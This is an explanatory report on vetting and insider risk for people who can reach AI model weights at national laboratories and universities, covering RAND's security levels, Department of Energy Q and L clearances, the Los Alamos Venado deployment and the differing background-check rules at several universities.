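# Staff vetting and insider risk at research facilities that host AI model weights

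## Who can reach the weights at a hosting facility, and what vetting is for

Staff vetting means checking a person's identity, history, ties and conduct before or after an organization gives that person access to something it wants to protect. Governments have long vetted people who handle nuclear material and state secrets. The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the numbers that make up the trained model, are a newer thing to protect. At a hosting facility (a national laboratory or university that keeps the weights on its computers), the people who could copy, alter or leak them include many who never worked for the developer, such as the staff who run the machine, the researchers who use it, and the building's cleaners and guards.

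### What weights are, and why nobody can recall a copy

A language model processes text using billions of learned numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. Training is slow and expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by RAND, a nonprofit research institute in California, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

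The money spent on training a model produces a file of weights, which runs to terabytes for the largest models. Someone who steals the file can use the model without the training data or the training budget. They need only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, roughly three quarters of a word). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights.

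Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and whoever has the copy can make more. The developer cannot change the stolen copy and can only build better models until it is out of date. The developer's external filters, misuse monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they do not apply to the stolen copy. A model's refusals of harmful requests come mainly from training, so they are copied with the weights, but whoever holds the copy can remove them with further training. Stolen weights would therefore pose risks much like those of openly released models, potentially without any of the mitigations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks.

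RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be right if a leak by someone who held the files legitimately does not count as theft. Vetting is supposed to prevent that kind of leak.

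### The people around a research computer

The most important fact about any job at a hosting facility is whether it gives unilateral access, meaning that one person acting alone can read, copy or change the weights. A research computer is usually a cluster of many machines that share one storage system. Users log in, keep their files in a project folder and send computing tasks to a queue, and the folder's permissions determine who can open it. RAND mentions only some of the jobs that follow. The rest are based on how such clusters normally work, and a given facility may divide the labor differently.

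System administrators install software, create accounts and make repairs, so their own accounts can override the permissions on everyone else's files. Unless someone else holds the encryption keys, an administrator acting alone can read, copy and change the weights. Encryption reduces this access but doesn't eliminate it, because a running model normally needs its weights in readable form in the machine's memory. Some processors can shield that memory, a technique called confidential computing, but RAND judged them not ready for production in mid-2024. Administrators often manage the activity logs too, which is a good reason to use logs that accept new entries but no edits, as RAND recommends.

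Storage engineers run the file system and the backups. They can usually reach anything on disk that administrators can, and every backup is another copy of the weights to protect. Network engineers control the routes in and out of the cluster and the filters on them, but they do not see the weights themselves if traffic inside the facility is encrypted. Although they ordinarily cannot reach the weights alone, they can remove a barrier that everyone else relies on, deliberately or by mistake. RAND singles out staff who manage storage configuration, and the engineers who keep services running, for training on configuration errors.

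Operators watch the machine around the clock, restart failed parts and swap drives. An operator with a restricted account cannot read the weights alone if the drives are encrypted. At a small center, however, the operator may also be the administrator and so be able to read them. Vendor technicians repair hardware on site or fix faults remotely, sometimes with very high privileges for as long as the repair takes. That can briefly give unilateral access to someone whom another company hired and may not have vetted. RAND treats vendors with access to information as a separate route of attack, and from its third security level upward it would give no outside service access to the weights.

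Cleaners and guards normally have no account on the machine, but they can enter the building, often at night and often alone. RAND notes that a service can pose a risk even if it has nothing to do with the sensitive system, because access to the room is enough. It cites attackers who posed as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and tampered with computers there. Physical access seldom lets someone reach the weights on their own, but it can help somebody else reach them.

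Researchers can also reach the weights. A principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project and answers for its funding, typically decides who joins the project's group on the cluster. Staff scientists, who are permanent or long-term research employees, and graduate students do most of the hands-on work. Everyone in the group usually has the same permissions on the shared project folder, so a first-year student may have the same access as the principal investigator.

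Whether that access is unilateral depends on the research. A student who only sends questions to a model and gets text back never touches the weights, but one who retrains the model or studies its internal workings (interpretability research) usually does. RAND wants authorized users to work through software that makes copying hard, but it concedes that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research, give full access to the weights. A university would want to do these kinds of work with a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

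Insiders already have legitimate access and need no elaborate intrusion, and even junior ones could substantially threaten AI models, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing document of a US intelligence research program on sabotaged models. The claim about junior staff rests on a single incident about which little is public, so it shows that such a threat is possible but not how common it is.

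RAND's third security level would allow at most 100 people to run their own code against the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out; at most 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network; and at most 20 to copy them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A hosting facility makes these limits harder to meet because its administrators and storage engineers count in addition to the developer's own.

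### Three kinds of insider

In this report, an insider is a person with authorized access who uses it, knowingly or not, to do harm. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies lessons from human insiders to AI systems, describes an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The paper compares known cases on several scales. Two of them, how deliberately the person acts and how far someone outside directs the action, are the usual basis for classifying insiders.

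A malicious insider acts deliberately and on their own behalf, out of greed, grievance or conviction. A recruited or coerced insider acts for an outsider, and Martin and Mercer see the greatest potential for harm when that outsider is capable, such as a hostile state. A careless insider means no harm but may leave a folder open to the wrong group, or make a second copy for convenience and forget about it. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people with no bad intent. Training and sensible system design help more against this risk than background checks, which do little.

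The boundaries are unclear in practice. RAND notes that a recruiter can hide whom he works for and tailor his story to the employee's beliefs. The employee may think the favor is harmless or the cause is good. Someone recruited this way knows of no foreign contact to declare, so he can fill out a form without lying.

RAND lists five human-intelligence routes to the weights. Three involve individuals: bribery or willing cooperation, extortion, and the placement of candidates whom an adversary has prepared before they apply. The other two involve the institution. An outside party may gain leverage over it, for instance through grants or investments that look innocent at first, or its leaders may approve the access. Universities depend on grants, and screening every student in the building would not stop a funder from gaining this kind of leverage.

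How likely any of this is is a matter of judgment. RAND's ratings come from workshops and interviews with 32 experts, whose opinions on human intelligence varied widely, although they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on research ideas, found experts more worried about human intelligence than about any other category. But ideas are easier to leak than weights, because an employee can reveal one over dinner, while someone who wants a frontier model has to move a very large file, a transfer that a facility can watch for.

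### RAND's attackers and security levels

Insiders are only one of the threats a hosting facility faces. Most people in this field now use a scale from RAND's 2024 study, which sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Matching security level |
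|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
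| OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations of this kind |
| OC5: the top such institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

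The wording weakens toward the bottom of the table, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. RAND intended the levels as benchmarks for comparison, not as a standard to certify against.

RAND's security levels first address insiders at SL3. RAND leaves them out of SL2, though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a facility could follow good commercial practice throughout and still have no protection against its own staff. SL3 covers only part of the insider threat. The insider in OC3 is someone like a disgruntled employee, while an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, since RAND counts human-intelligence specialists among the people such operations employ.

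RAND had AI companies in mind, but one of the five environments it considered is a separate organization running the model on its own premises, as a hosting facility does. RAND covered theft and copying of weights but left out tampering, which an administrator with write access could also do.

Later work builds on the same scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted it to research ideas. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, describes a project based on RAND's blueprint, with more than 50 participants, from AI laboratories to chip suppliers. The resulting draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), also takes the term SL5 from RAND.

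### What vetting is for

Vetting lowers the chance that a person with access will misuse it, but does not limit what that person could do. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with unilateral access has a one in a thousand chance of misusing it in a given year, and that they act independently. Among 100 such people, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 percent a year. Vetting that halved the individual risk would reduce this to about 4.9 percent, while cutting the group to 20 people without better vetting would reduce it to about 2 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, but the comparison shows why proposals for protecting weights pair vetting with limits on access, such as two-person control (a rule that a sensitive action needs two authorized people).

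Vetting belongs to the wider practice of personnel security, which Martin and Mercer divide into three parts. Pre-trust measures come before the decision to give someone access. They include confirming identity, checking for a criminal record, verifying the applicant's stated education and work history, and sometimes checking for serious money trouble or known links to hostile parties. In-trust measures apply while the person has access, and consist of monitoring, support for staff in difficulty, and confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns. Foundations, such as governance and workplace culture, support both.

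Most known insiders became active after they joined, according to Martin and Mercer, and deliberate infiltration is less common. These proportions may not be accurate, because the best-hidden insiders are never counted. Checks at hiring can find a past that should rule someone out, but they can't find a debt or grievance that develops later. Martin and Mercer also acknowledge that many established practices in the field are supported by only limited evidence.

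*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, and its agenda includes personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities. Those leaders did not score vetting among the ten most important items, two of which concern hardware protection for weights.

Martin and Mercer's scheme has no separate part for what happens after trust ends. That is a large gap to leave to the foundations at a university, where students graduate, visiting researchers go home and contracts run out. Martin and Mercer do warn that people tend to accumulate access because nobody cancels their old rights when they change roles. The same neglect can leave a departed student with a working account, and a check at admission will not close it.

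## Department of Energy Q and L clearances, and laboratory staff who hold neither

The most thorough vetting at American research laboratories comes with a security clearance, a government decision that a person may have access to classified information or to special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium). The Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories, grants its own clearances, called Q and L. By law, they cover access to classified matter and nuclear material. A company's model weights are normally neither, so these clearances are not normally available for screening people who could reach the weights.

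The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), an order revised in October 2024, sets the clearance rules. Contractors' employees go through the same process as federal employees, which matters because companies and universities run nearly all of the laboratories under contract.

### One applicant, from request to decision

Suppose Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, one of three laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, hires a storage engineer to run the file system of a classified supercomputer. She cannot apply for a clearance herself. Sandia has to request one from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department responsible for nuclear weapons, and show that her work requires it. The order forbids requests made only for convenience, in anticipation of unspecified classified work, or to build up a reserve of cleared staff. A laboratory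 therefore could not clear its administrators in advance only because it expected to receive a company's weights next year.

Sandia National Laboratories reviews the background of every new employee, even for jobs that need no clearance, according to its *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*. For employees who do need a clearance, this review comes before the government's. Contracting companies must review their own staff before putting them forward. Applicants for a clearance must prove that they are US citizens and at least 18, take a drug test and give their fingerprints. The Department of Energy tells applicants that state laws permitting marijuana make no difference, because federal law still prohibits it.

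She then fills out Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the government's questionnaire for national security positions. It covers where she has lived, worked and studied, as well as any arrests, her finances, her foreign ties, and her drug and alcohol use. Security staff check the form for gaps, and a federal employee must approve it before it goes to the investigators.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, conducts most federal background investigations, partly through contractors, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest*. The FBI handles cases involving special access programs (classified projects with extra restrictions) and posts that need Senate confirmation. Investigators search criminal, credit, employment and education records. Depending on the level of clearance, they may also interview the applicant and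 others, such as relatives, neighbors and colleagues.

Investigators send their report to NNSA's personnel security office for adjudication, in which an official weighs the findings and grants or refuses access. Only a trained federal employee may make the final determination. Adjudicators use 13 national guidelines, issued in their present form in June 2017. The guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. The last of these includes past misuse of computer systems, which is a concern with anyone who will administer a machine.

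Under the rules, the adjudicator must grant the clearance if nothing of concern under the guidelines has come to light. Anything that does come to light counts as derogatory information and raises a question about the applicant. The adjudicator can try to settle it with written questions, a recorded interview, a credit report, a mental health evaluation or advice from counterintelligence staff. The adjudicator then considers how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, and whether someone could use it to pressure her. Bankruptcy and therapy do not disqualify anyone by themselves. Applicants must explain unfiled tax returns or living with someone who uses illegal drugs.

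A statute called the Bond Amendment bars current unlawful drug users from holding a Q or L clearance. It also bars people who have served at least a year in prison for a crime, been dishonorably discharged from the military, or been officially found mentally incompetent, though the Department can waive these three bars.

The Department of Energy must grant a clearance when an applicant's file contains no adverse information, so the process depends on what the records, the references and the applicant reveal. RAND lists candidates prepared in advance by an adversary as one route to model weights. Such a candidate would presumably have an unremarkable file.

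NNSA tells Sandia whether it has granted the clearance but gives no reasons. If it has, the engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement and may then see classified information, but only what she needs for her work. She must report certain events, such as foreign travel, as they happen, and the government checks records on her throughout her time in the post, a practice called continuous vetting. A few especially sensitive programs also use polygraph tests.

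When someone no longer needs a clearance, the sponsoring office has three working days to notify the security office, which then has three more to withdraw it. Withdrawing a clearance does not by itself close the person's computer account.

### Denial and appeal

If the adjudicator cannot settle a concern, the Department begins an administrative review under part 710 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The applicant receives a letter listing each concern, and she has 20 calendar days to request a hearing before an administrative judge. She may bring a lawyer at her own expense, and she must show why she should have the clearance. If she declines a hearing, an NNSA official makes the first decision, usually within about 30 days.

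The Department of Energy last overhauled these procedures in *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016). The judge must now open the hearing within 60 days of the request, down from 90, and decide within 30 days of receiving the transcript. Either side can appeal to a panel, which considers only the evidence already on record. A member of the public objected that applicants could no longer show that their rehabilitation had continued after the hearing. The Department acknowledged this effect but argued that new evidence belongs before a judge, who can question witnesses and consult a psychologist, and that Defense Department appeals work the same way. After a final denial, the applicant must wait at least a year before asking the Department to reconsider.

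When the Department sees an immediate threat to national security or to a facility, it can suspend a clearance first and hold the review afterward. A university that wrote its own vetting rules for people with access to weights would also need a quick way to cut off someone's access and a fair way for that person to respond.

### How Q and L differ

| | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match elsewhere in government | Secret | Top Secret |
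| Ordinary national security information | Up to Secret | Up to Top Secret |
| Restricted Data (nuclear weapons and related secrets) | Confidential only | All levels |
| Special nuclear material | Categories II and III | Category I as well, including smaller amounts that could add up to it |
| Investigation under the five-tier system | Tier 3 | Tier 5 |
| Who can hold it | US citizens aged 18 or over | US citizens aged 18 or over |

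The match with Secret and Top Secret comes from the Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2011), an order that has since lapsed. Under it, the Department accepted a Top Secret clearance as the basis for a Q and a Secret clearance as the basis for an L. The match is rough, because an L holder can read Secret diplomatic cables if the job calls for it, but not Secret Restricted Data, which needs a Q. A Top Secret clearance from another agency also does not give access to Restricted Data on its own. The Department still has to approve the Q, though it can usually rely on the other agency's investigation, and the order gave it five working days to decide whether to do so.

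The citizenship requirement would affect AI research most, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. Dual citizens can apply. Non-citizens can get at most a limited access authorization, which the Department reserves for rare cases when a mission urgently needs a person's unusual skills and no qualified citizen is available. Recipients also need an investigation at the Top Secret level and may see only what the US government would release to their own countries.

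A government-wide reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 is merging the five tiers in the table into three, for low, moderate and high risk. An L will require the middle tier and a Q the highest. The reform also replaces the reinvestigation every few years with continuous vetting. The Department of Energy's October 2024 order still includes Tier 1 checks, and it requires security offices to collect a new SF-86 from each clearance holder every five years until the Department has put the reform into effect. A year later, Berkeley Lab's *Security Clearances* (2025) described clearance holders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California as being in continuous vetting but still subject to reinvestigation every five years.

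Investigations for a Q also cost more, because interviews take far more labor than record searches. In recent years, an investigation at the Top Secret level has cost the sponsoring agency several thousand dollars, compared with a few hundred for one at the Secret level. The Department doesn't promise applicants a decision date, because the time depends on the clearance level, the complexity of the case and the investigators' backlog. Past residence or work abroad can also lengthen the process. Clearances commonly take months, so a student on a ten-week summer project could leave before receiving a decision. Temporary eligibility can shorten the wait, but the Department allows it only for urgent or exceptional needs.

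### Why a company's weights fall outside the system

A Q or L clearance is available only to people who need access to classified information or special nuclear material. Model weights are not nuclear material, and two separate bodies of law determine whether they could be classified.

Executive Order 13526 governs ordinary national security information. It lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and its disclosure could be expected to damage national security. Officials could probably make a case for damage with some frontier models, but the ownership and control requirement is an obstacle because a company that trains a model on its own computers with its own money is not producing it for the government.

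Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, no matter who wrote it down. The category covers only information about nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material and the use of that material to produce energy. A general model trained on public text would not normally fall within it.

Several things could change this. The most likely at a weapons laboratory is further training on classified data. Because models can reproduce parts of their training data, officials would have good reason to classify the resulting weights, and everyone who handled them would then need a clearance. The government might also gain enough control over a particular copy, through a contract or a purchase, to argue that it may classify that copy, though this is harder to argue when the developer keeps an identical file on its own servers. Congress could also create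 a new category of protected information, as it did for nuclear secrets in 1946.

Another possibility is to designate the jobs as sensitive, which federal agencies can do even when a position involves no classified information. A later proposal to amend part 710, again titled *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, would extend the Department's review procedures to people in sensitive positions who need no clearance. If the Department could designate administrators' jobs at a hosting facility as sensitive, it could investigate them about as thoroughly as clearance holders without claiming that the weights were secret. Much would depend on whether it could do this for contractors' employees, who make up most of the laboratory workforce.

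Classifying the weights would add vetting, but it would also exclude most foreign researchers and make it a crime to share the weights with people who lack clearance. A company that sells access to the same model could hardly accept these restrictions. For a commercial model, designating positions as sensitive seems more workable.

### OpenAI's model on the Venado supercomputer

A laboratory can also put unclassified weights on a classified computer, so that nobody without a clearance can reach them. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has done this with a model from OpenAI.

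On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced an agreement to put o1 or another of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with help from Microsoft (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Researchers at Los Alamos and the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. Los Alamos said in its own announcement that the machine would move to a secure, classified network. The move was still under way in mid-May, according to the laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado had moved and was running o3.

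Venado spent its first year on open science, including work on materials, disease treatment and the electrical grid. Its new uses include studying how plutonium ages and working on guardrails against biological threats. The laboratory had always planned to move the machine to a secure network, so the need to protect OpenAI's weights does not seem to have prompted the move.

Los Alamos describes o3 as running on Venado's own processors, so a copy of the weights must be on the machine. Users on a classified network, which the government keeps separate from the internet, could not simply send their questions to OpenAI's servers. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the August one from Los Alamos covers how the laboratory stores the weights, whether it encrypts them, or which administrators can access them.

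Neither organization published a list of who held which clearance. The Department requires a clearance to see classified information, so the researchers who use Venado and the staff who run it should all have one. Many probably need a Q, because research on plutonium for weapons is likely to involve Secret Restricted Data. OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would consult on AI safety, and it promised a careful and selective review of how the laboratories would use the model.

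This screening is far stronger than what most people with access to a commercial model undergo, but it is meant to protect nuclear secrets and protects the weights only because they are on the same machine. Need-to-know rules apply to classified information, so they do not stop a cleared administrator from opening an unclassified weights file. Preventing that requires file permissions, encryption or two-person control. Adjudicators also assess the risk to national security, which only partly overlaps with the risk to a company's property. An employee who would never pass secrets to a foreign government might still take a file to a new employer.

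The arrangement also works only for research that belongs on a classified network. Los Alamos planned another AI machine for 2026, dedicated to basic scientific research. Basic research usually takes place on open networks, and if a company's weights were put on such a machine, the clearance requirement would not apply.

### The basic check for staff without a clearance

Laboratory employees who need no clearance may still need a federal identity card, the personal identity verification (PIV) credential, to enter federal buildings unescorted or use federal computer systems. The Department of Energy order also sets the rules for these credentials. A PIV credential normally requires a Tier 1 investigation, which is the lightest of the five tiers and consists mainly of record checks.

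The Department refuses the card to known or suspected terrorists and to people whose identity it cannot verify or who lied about it. It also refuses the card to anyone it has a reasonable basis to believe will misuse the card or federal computer systems, or seek unauthorized access to protected information. Protected information includes proprietary information, so in principle this ground covers a company's weights, but a search of criminal and identity records will seldom reveal that someone intends to copy them. For people who need neither a clearance nor a suitability review for federal employment, the Department may also weigh misconduct at work, dishonesty, criminal conduct, or untreated alcohol or drug abuse.

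Foreign nationals can get the card only if they have lived in the United States continuously for the past three years, because the investigation relies on domestic records. For newer arrivals, the head of the departmental office concerned may approve a badge that is valid at one site only. Before issuing it, the Department runs their fingerprints through the FBI, checks their names against FBI files and a terrorist screening database, and confirms their immigration status. According to the order, these checks give limited results and do not amount to a Tier 1 investigation. The Department of Energy's *Limited Change to DOE O 142.3B, Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2022) adds a separate risk-based review for foreign nationals, which takes export control rules into account and applies even at sites where nothing is classified. A doctoral student who arrived from abroad last autumn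 may therefore have passed a review of the risk her visit poses, but nobody has investigated her past as an SF-86 investigation would.

The Department's refusal of a clearance does not automatically bar a person from working at a laboratory. If the employer keeps that person on, the Department may consider them for the identity card under the lighter standards, though it can withhold the card because of the refusal alone. For example, an administrator might be refused a Q clearance because of foreign ties and then move to an unclassified cluster. If that cluster held frontier weights, the administrator would have access to them, and the laboratory would not know why NNSA had refused the clearance.

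When the Department receives credible information that a cardholder presents an imminent risk, it must suspend or revoke the card, alert staff at the entrances and end the person's computer access, including remote access. The Department relies on someone reporting the risk, because a card alone does not subject its holder to the regular record checks that clearance holders undergo under continuous vetting.

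### An open-science laboratory

Little of the clearance system applies at laboratories devoted to open research, such as Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Berkeley Lab does no classified work on site and holds no special nuclear material. Its staff and visitors come from all over the world, and it runs one of the Department's main supercomputing centers for unclassified science.

Berkeley Lab reports that fewer than 50 of its staff hold clearances or serve Department headquarters, the groups to whom the Department issues the federal identity card. The laboratory does not require other staff to have the card. It plans for all eligible staff to have one by 2032, but people will still not need it to log in to the laboratory's computer systems, so the card will not determine who can reach files on the cluster.

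To request a clearance, a Berkeley Lab manager must show that the employee needs to know classified information for an authorized government function, works on national security projects, or has to join classified discussions with Department offices. The laboratory's deputy director signs every request. A systems administrator whose only sensitive duty was looking after a company's weights would probably meet none of these criteria.

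Berkeley Lab's rules forbid anyone to create, access or store classified information on site, so if the government classified a company's weights, they would have to be held elsewhere. Currently, a laboratory of this kind can hold a company's weights only if they remain unclassified, and it would have to devise its own vetting for the people who run the computer.

### What the Genesis Mission order asks for

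Open-science and weapons laboratories are now part of one program. On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an executive order that directs the Secretary of Energy to build a shared AI platform for research. The platform is to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, scientific datasets, and AI models and agents. The order gave the Secretary 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to seek to demonstrate a first working version on at least one scientific problem.

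The order requires the Secretary to set "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity for non-federal collaborators who use the datasets, models and computing environments. He must also establish procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators." The order specifies no clearance level, minimum investigation or citizenship rule. It sets deadlines of 60 to 270 days for several other tasks, but none for the vetting procedures.

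Taken literally, the Department's highest standard of vetting for staff in general is the one required for a Q clearance. The Department cannot apply that standard to everyone on the platform, because it is not allowed to grant a Q to someone who does not need classified information. The Secretary therefore has to decide what to require of a university chemist who wants to run an unclassified model, which could be the basic identity card, the review for foreign nationals or something new. LawAI, an organization that studies AI law, observes that the order requires strong vetting of external users and compliance with classification rules but does not refer to any new or existing regulations.

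The order creates pressure to admit many users, too. It calls for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships that place people at the national laboratories and give them access to the platform. It also calls for partnerships with companies and universities under standard agreements, including agreements to share models. The Secretary must report every year on how many people, including student researchers, use the platform and how they use it. The report is not required to cover vetting.

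Light vetting may be enough for people who only send questions to a model, if the software reliably keeps them from the weights. But a model-sharing agreement could put a company's weights on a machine that visiting students and university staff use. The Department would vet these people in addition to any checks their universities had done.

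## What universities check, and the gap for graduate students and contractors

Universities usually have a commercial vendor search a new employee's criminal records. The search takes a few days and costs tens of dollars, far less than a clearance investigation. Universities run it to keep people and property on campus safe, and each university decides which jobs require it. Three public universities with large supercomputing centers, in Illinois, Texas and California, have quite different rules for graduate students, fellows and contractors, any of whom might work with a model's weights.

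### What an ordinary check covers

If the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign wants to hire a storage engineer, it first sends her a written offer that depends on the result of a background check, under the campus's *Implementation Guidelines for the University of Illinois System Background Check Policy* (2021). Once she accepts, the human resources office orders the check from a vendor, HireRight, which asks for her consent online. HireRight searches national, state and county conviction records and the sex offender registries, and verifies her Social Security number. The check usually takes three to five business days, according to University of Illinois guidance for hiring departments (2016).

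If the search turns up nothing, she can start work. If it turns up a conviction, she has ten days to correct or explain it. A committee of human resources staff and university police then considers how serious and how old the offense is, whether it relates to the job, and what she has done since. The committee sees the report without her name on it. A senior official makes the decision, and the center learns only whether it may hire her.

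The standard check at Illinois does not confirm a candidate's degree, past jobs or references. The hiring department has to do that before it makes the offer, so the quality of these checks depends on how thorough one manager is. Other universities also treat these checks as extras. The basic package in the University of Texas at Austin's *Background Check Process* costs $29 and also includes a search of government sanctions lists. The department pays another $12 to verify a degree and $21 to verify past employment. The University of California's *PPSM-21* (2025), the hiring policy for its staff, recommends at least two reference checks but does not require any.

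Few university employees undergo a credit check. The University of Illinois runs them only for a small number of administrative jobs, and the department must get approval and mention the check in the job posting. California law allows credit checks only for certain jobs, among them jobs with access to confidential or proprietary information, including trade secrets, so a University of California campus could probably run one on an administrator who looked after a company's weights.

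The University of California Office of the President's *Background Check FAQ's* describes a standard search that covers every county from the past seven years. Federal law lets background check vendors report convictions of any age, but they generally cannot report an arrest more than seven years old that did not lead to a conviction, unless the job pays $75,000 or more.

A search of this kind would miss much of what worries people who protect weights. It does not cover relatives, employers or funding in other countries, all of which are on the government's clearance questionnaire. Without a credit report, it does not show debts. It also relies on American records, and newcomers have hardly any. Illinois has told hires who do not yet have a Social Security number to enter nine zeros on the vendor's form. A postdoctoral researcher who arrived last month will almost certainly pass, whatever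 his record at home. Vendors sell searches of foreign records, but even for youth camp workers, UT Austin orders them only when absolutely necessary.

Since 2025, the University of California has required finalists for staff jobs to disclose any final decision in the past seven years that they committed misconduct, including any breach of a previous employer's conduct rules. An administrator formally disciplined by a former employer for copying files would have to report it, but one who resigned before the employer reached a decision would not. For most jobs, the university contacts the former employer only if the candidate discloses something.

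These checks rarely lead to a withdrawn job offer. In the first year of the Illinois policy, the university system ran 11,815 checks and withdrew 11 offers, or roughly one per 1,070 checks (Associated Press, 2017). In 2018 it ran more than 13,000 checks and withdrew 25 offers, or roughly one per 520, according to *25 job offers revoked after U of Illinois background checks* (Associated Press, 2019). The figures do not include people who never applied because they expected to fail, and they cannot show whether any of the rejected candidates would have done harm.

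### Who gets checked

Whether someone gets even this check depends mostly on their job title and who pays them. The table covers criminal record checks only.

| Role | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University of Texas at Austin | UC San Diego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, including system administrators | Yes | Yes | If the job is "critical" |
| Faculty | Yes | Yes | Outside the staff policy |
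| Postdocs on the payroll | Yes | Yes | Outside the staff policy |
| Graduate research assistants | No, with exceptions | Yes | Outside the staff policy |
| Student system administrators | No, with exceptions | Yes | Probably, if the job is "critical" |
| Graduate fellows and volunteers | No, with exceptions | Depends on a questionnaire | Outside the staff policy |
| Contractors and vendor engineers | No, with exceptions | Depends on a questionnaire; the employer's own check can count | Outside the staff policy |

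The University of Illinois System's *U of I System Policy on Background Checks* (2015) exempts students, fellows, volunteers and contractors from checks unless they work with minors or hold a security-sensitive position. The Urbana-Champaign campus's examples of security-sensitive work are caring for children, handling cash, firearms or controlled drugs, and treating patients. The list does not include computing, but it is not exhaustive, and a center could ask human resources to add a job. Unless a center does so, a graduate student can hold the administrator password for a cluster without a background check, while the university checks a temporary office clerk who is not a student. The university would check the graduate student if she later joined the staff, but by then she may have had the same access for years.

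UC San Diego's *Background Checks* applies to staff whose jobs the campus designates as critical, including those with access to keys, computers or sensitive information. The systemwide policy extends this to people responsible for computers that store restricted information. A storage engineer should therefore get a check, as should a cleaner or guard with a building master key. Faculty, postdocs and graduate researchers hold academic appointments, which the staff policy does not cover. Unless the campus has added its own check for them, a postdoc who retrains the model could go unscreened.

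UT Austin comes closest to checking everyone. Its check covers student employees and stays valid for up to 60 months while the student remains enrolled. Under the University of Texas System's *UTS 124 Criminal Background Checks*, a student can reuse an old check only if the new job requires the same kind of check and the student is required to report any new charge or conviction, except for minor offenses punishable only by a fine.

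Policies vary just as much at other universities. The University of Central Florida's *3-011 Background Checks* covers graduate assistants but generally exempts undergraduates and volunteers. Florida State University checks graduate assistants only if their duties call for it. UTHealth Houston's *Criminal Background Checks* covers even visiting students and visiting scientists, because the university treats every position as security-sensitive. A developer that placed weights at several universities could not assume that they all checked the same groups of researchers.

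### Do graduate students get no vetting?

A graduate student can go through as many as four reviews before getting access to a model's weights, although people who work on AI security sometimes claim that graduate students get no vetting. Different offices run the reviews for different reasons, and not every student goes through all of them.

Universities first review graduate students at admission, when professors read their transcripts, letters of recommendation and statements of purpose. The university usually asks for an official transcript before the student enrolls. This review often confirms education better than a staff background check does. But professors are judging academic promise, and they seldom look into an applicant's finances or outside obligations.

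Students from abroad need a visa. State Department consular officers review the DS-160 application form, compare the applicant's name and fingerprints with government databases, and usually hold an interview. They can ask for a further security review in Washington when the field of study involves sensitive technology. Since June 2025 they have also examined applicants' social media. Under a 2020 presidential proclamation, they refuse many Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military.

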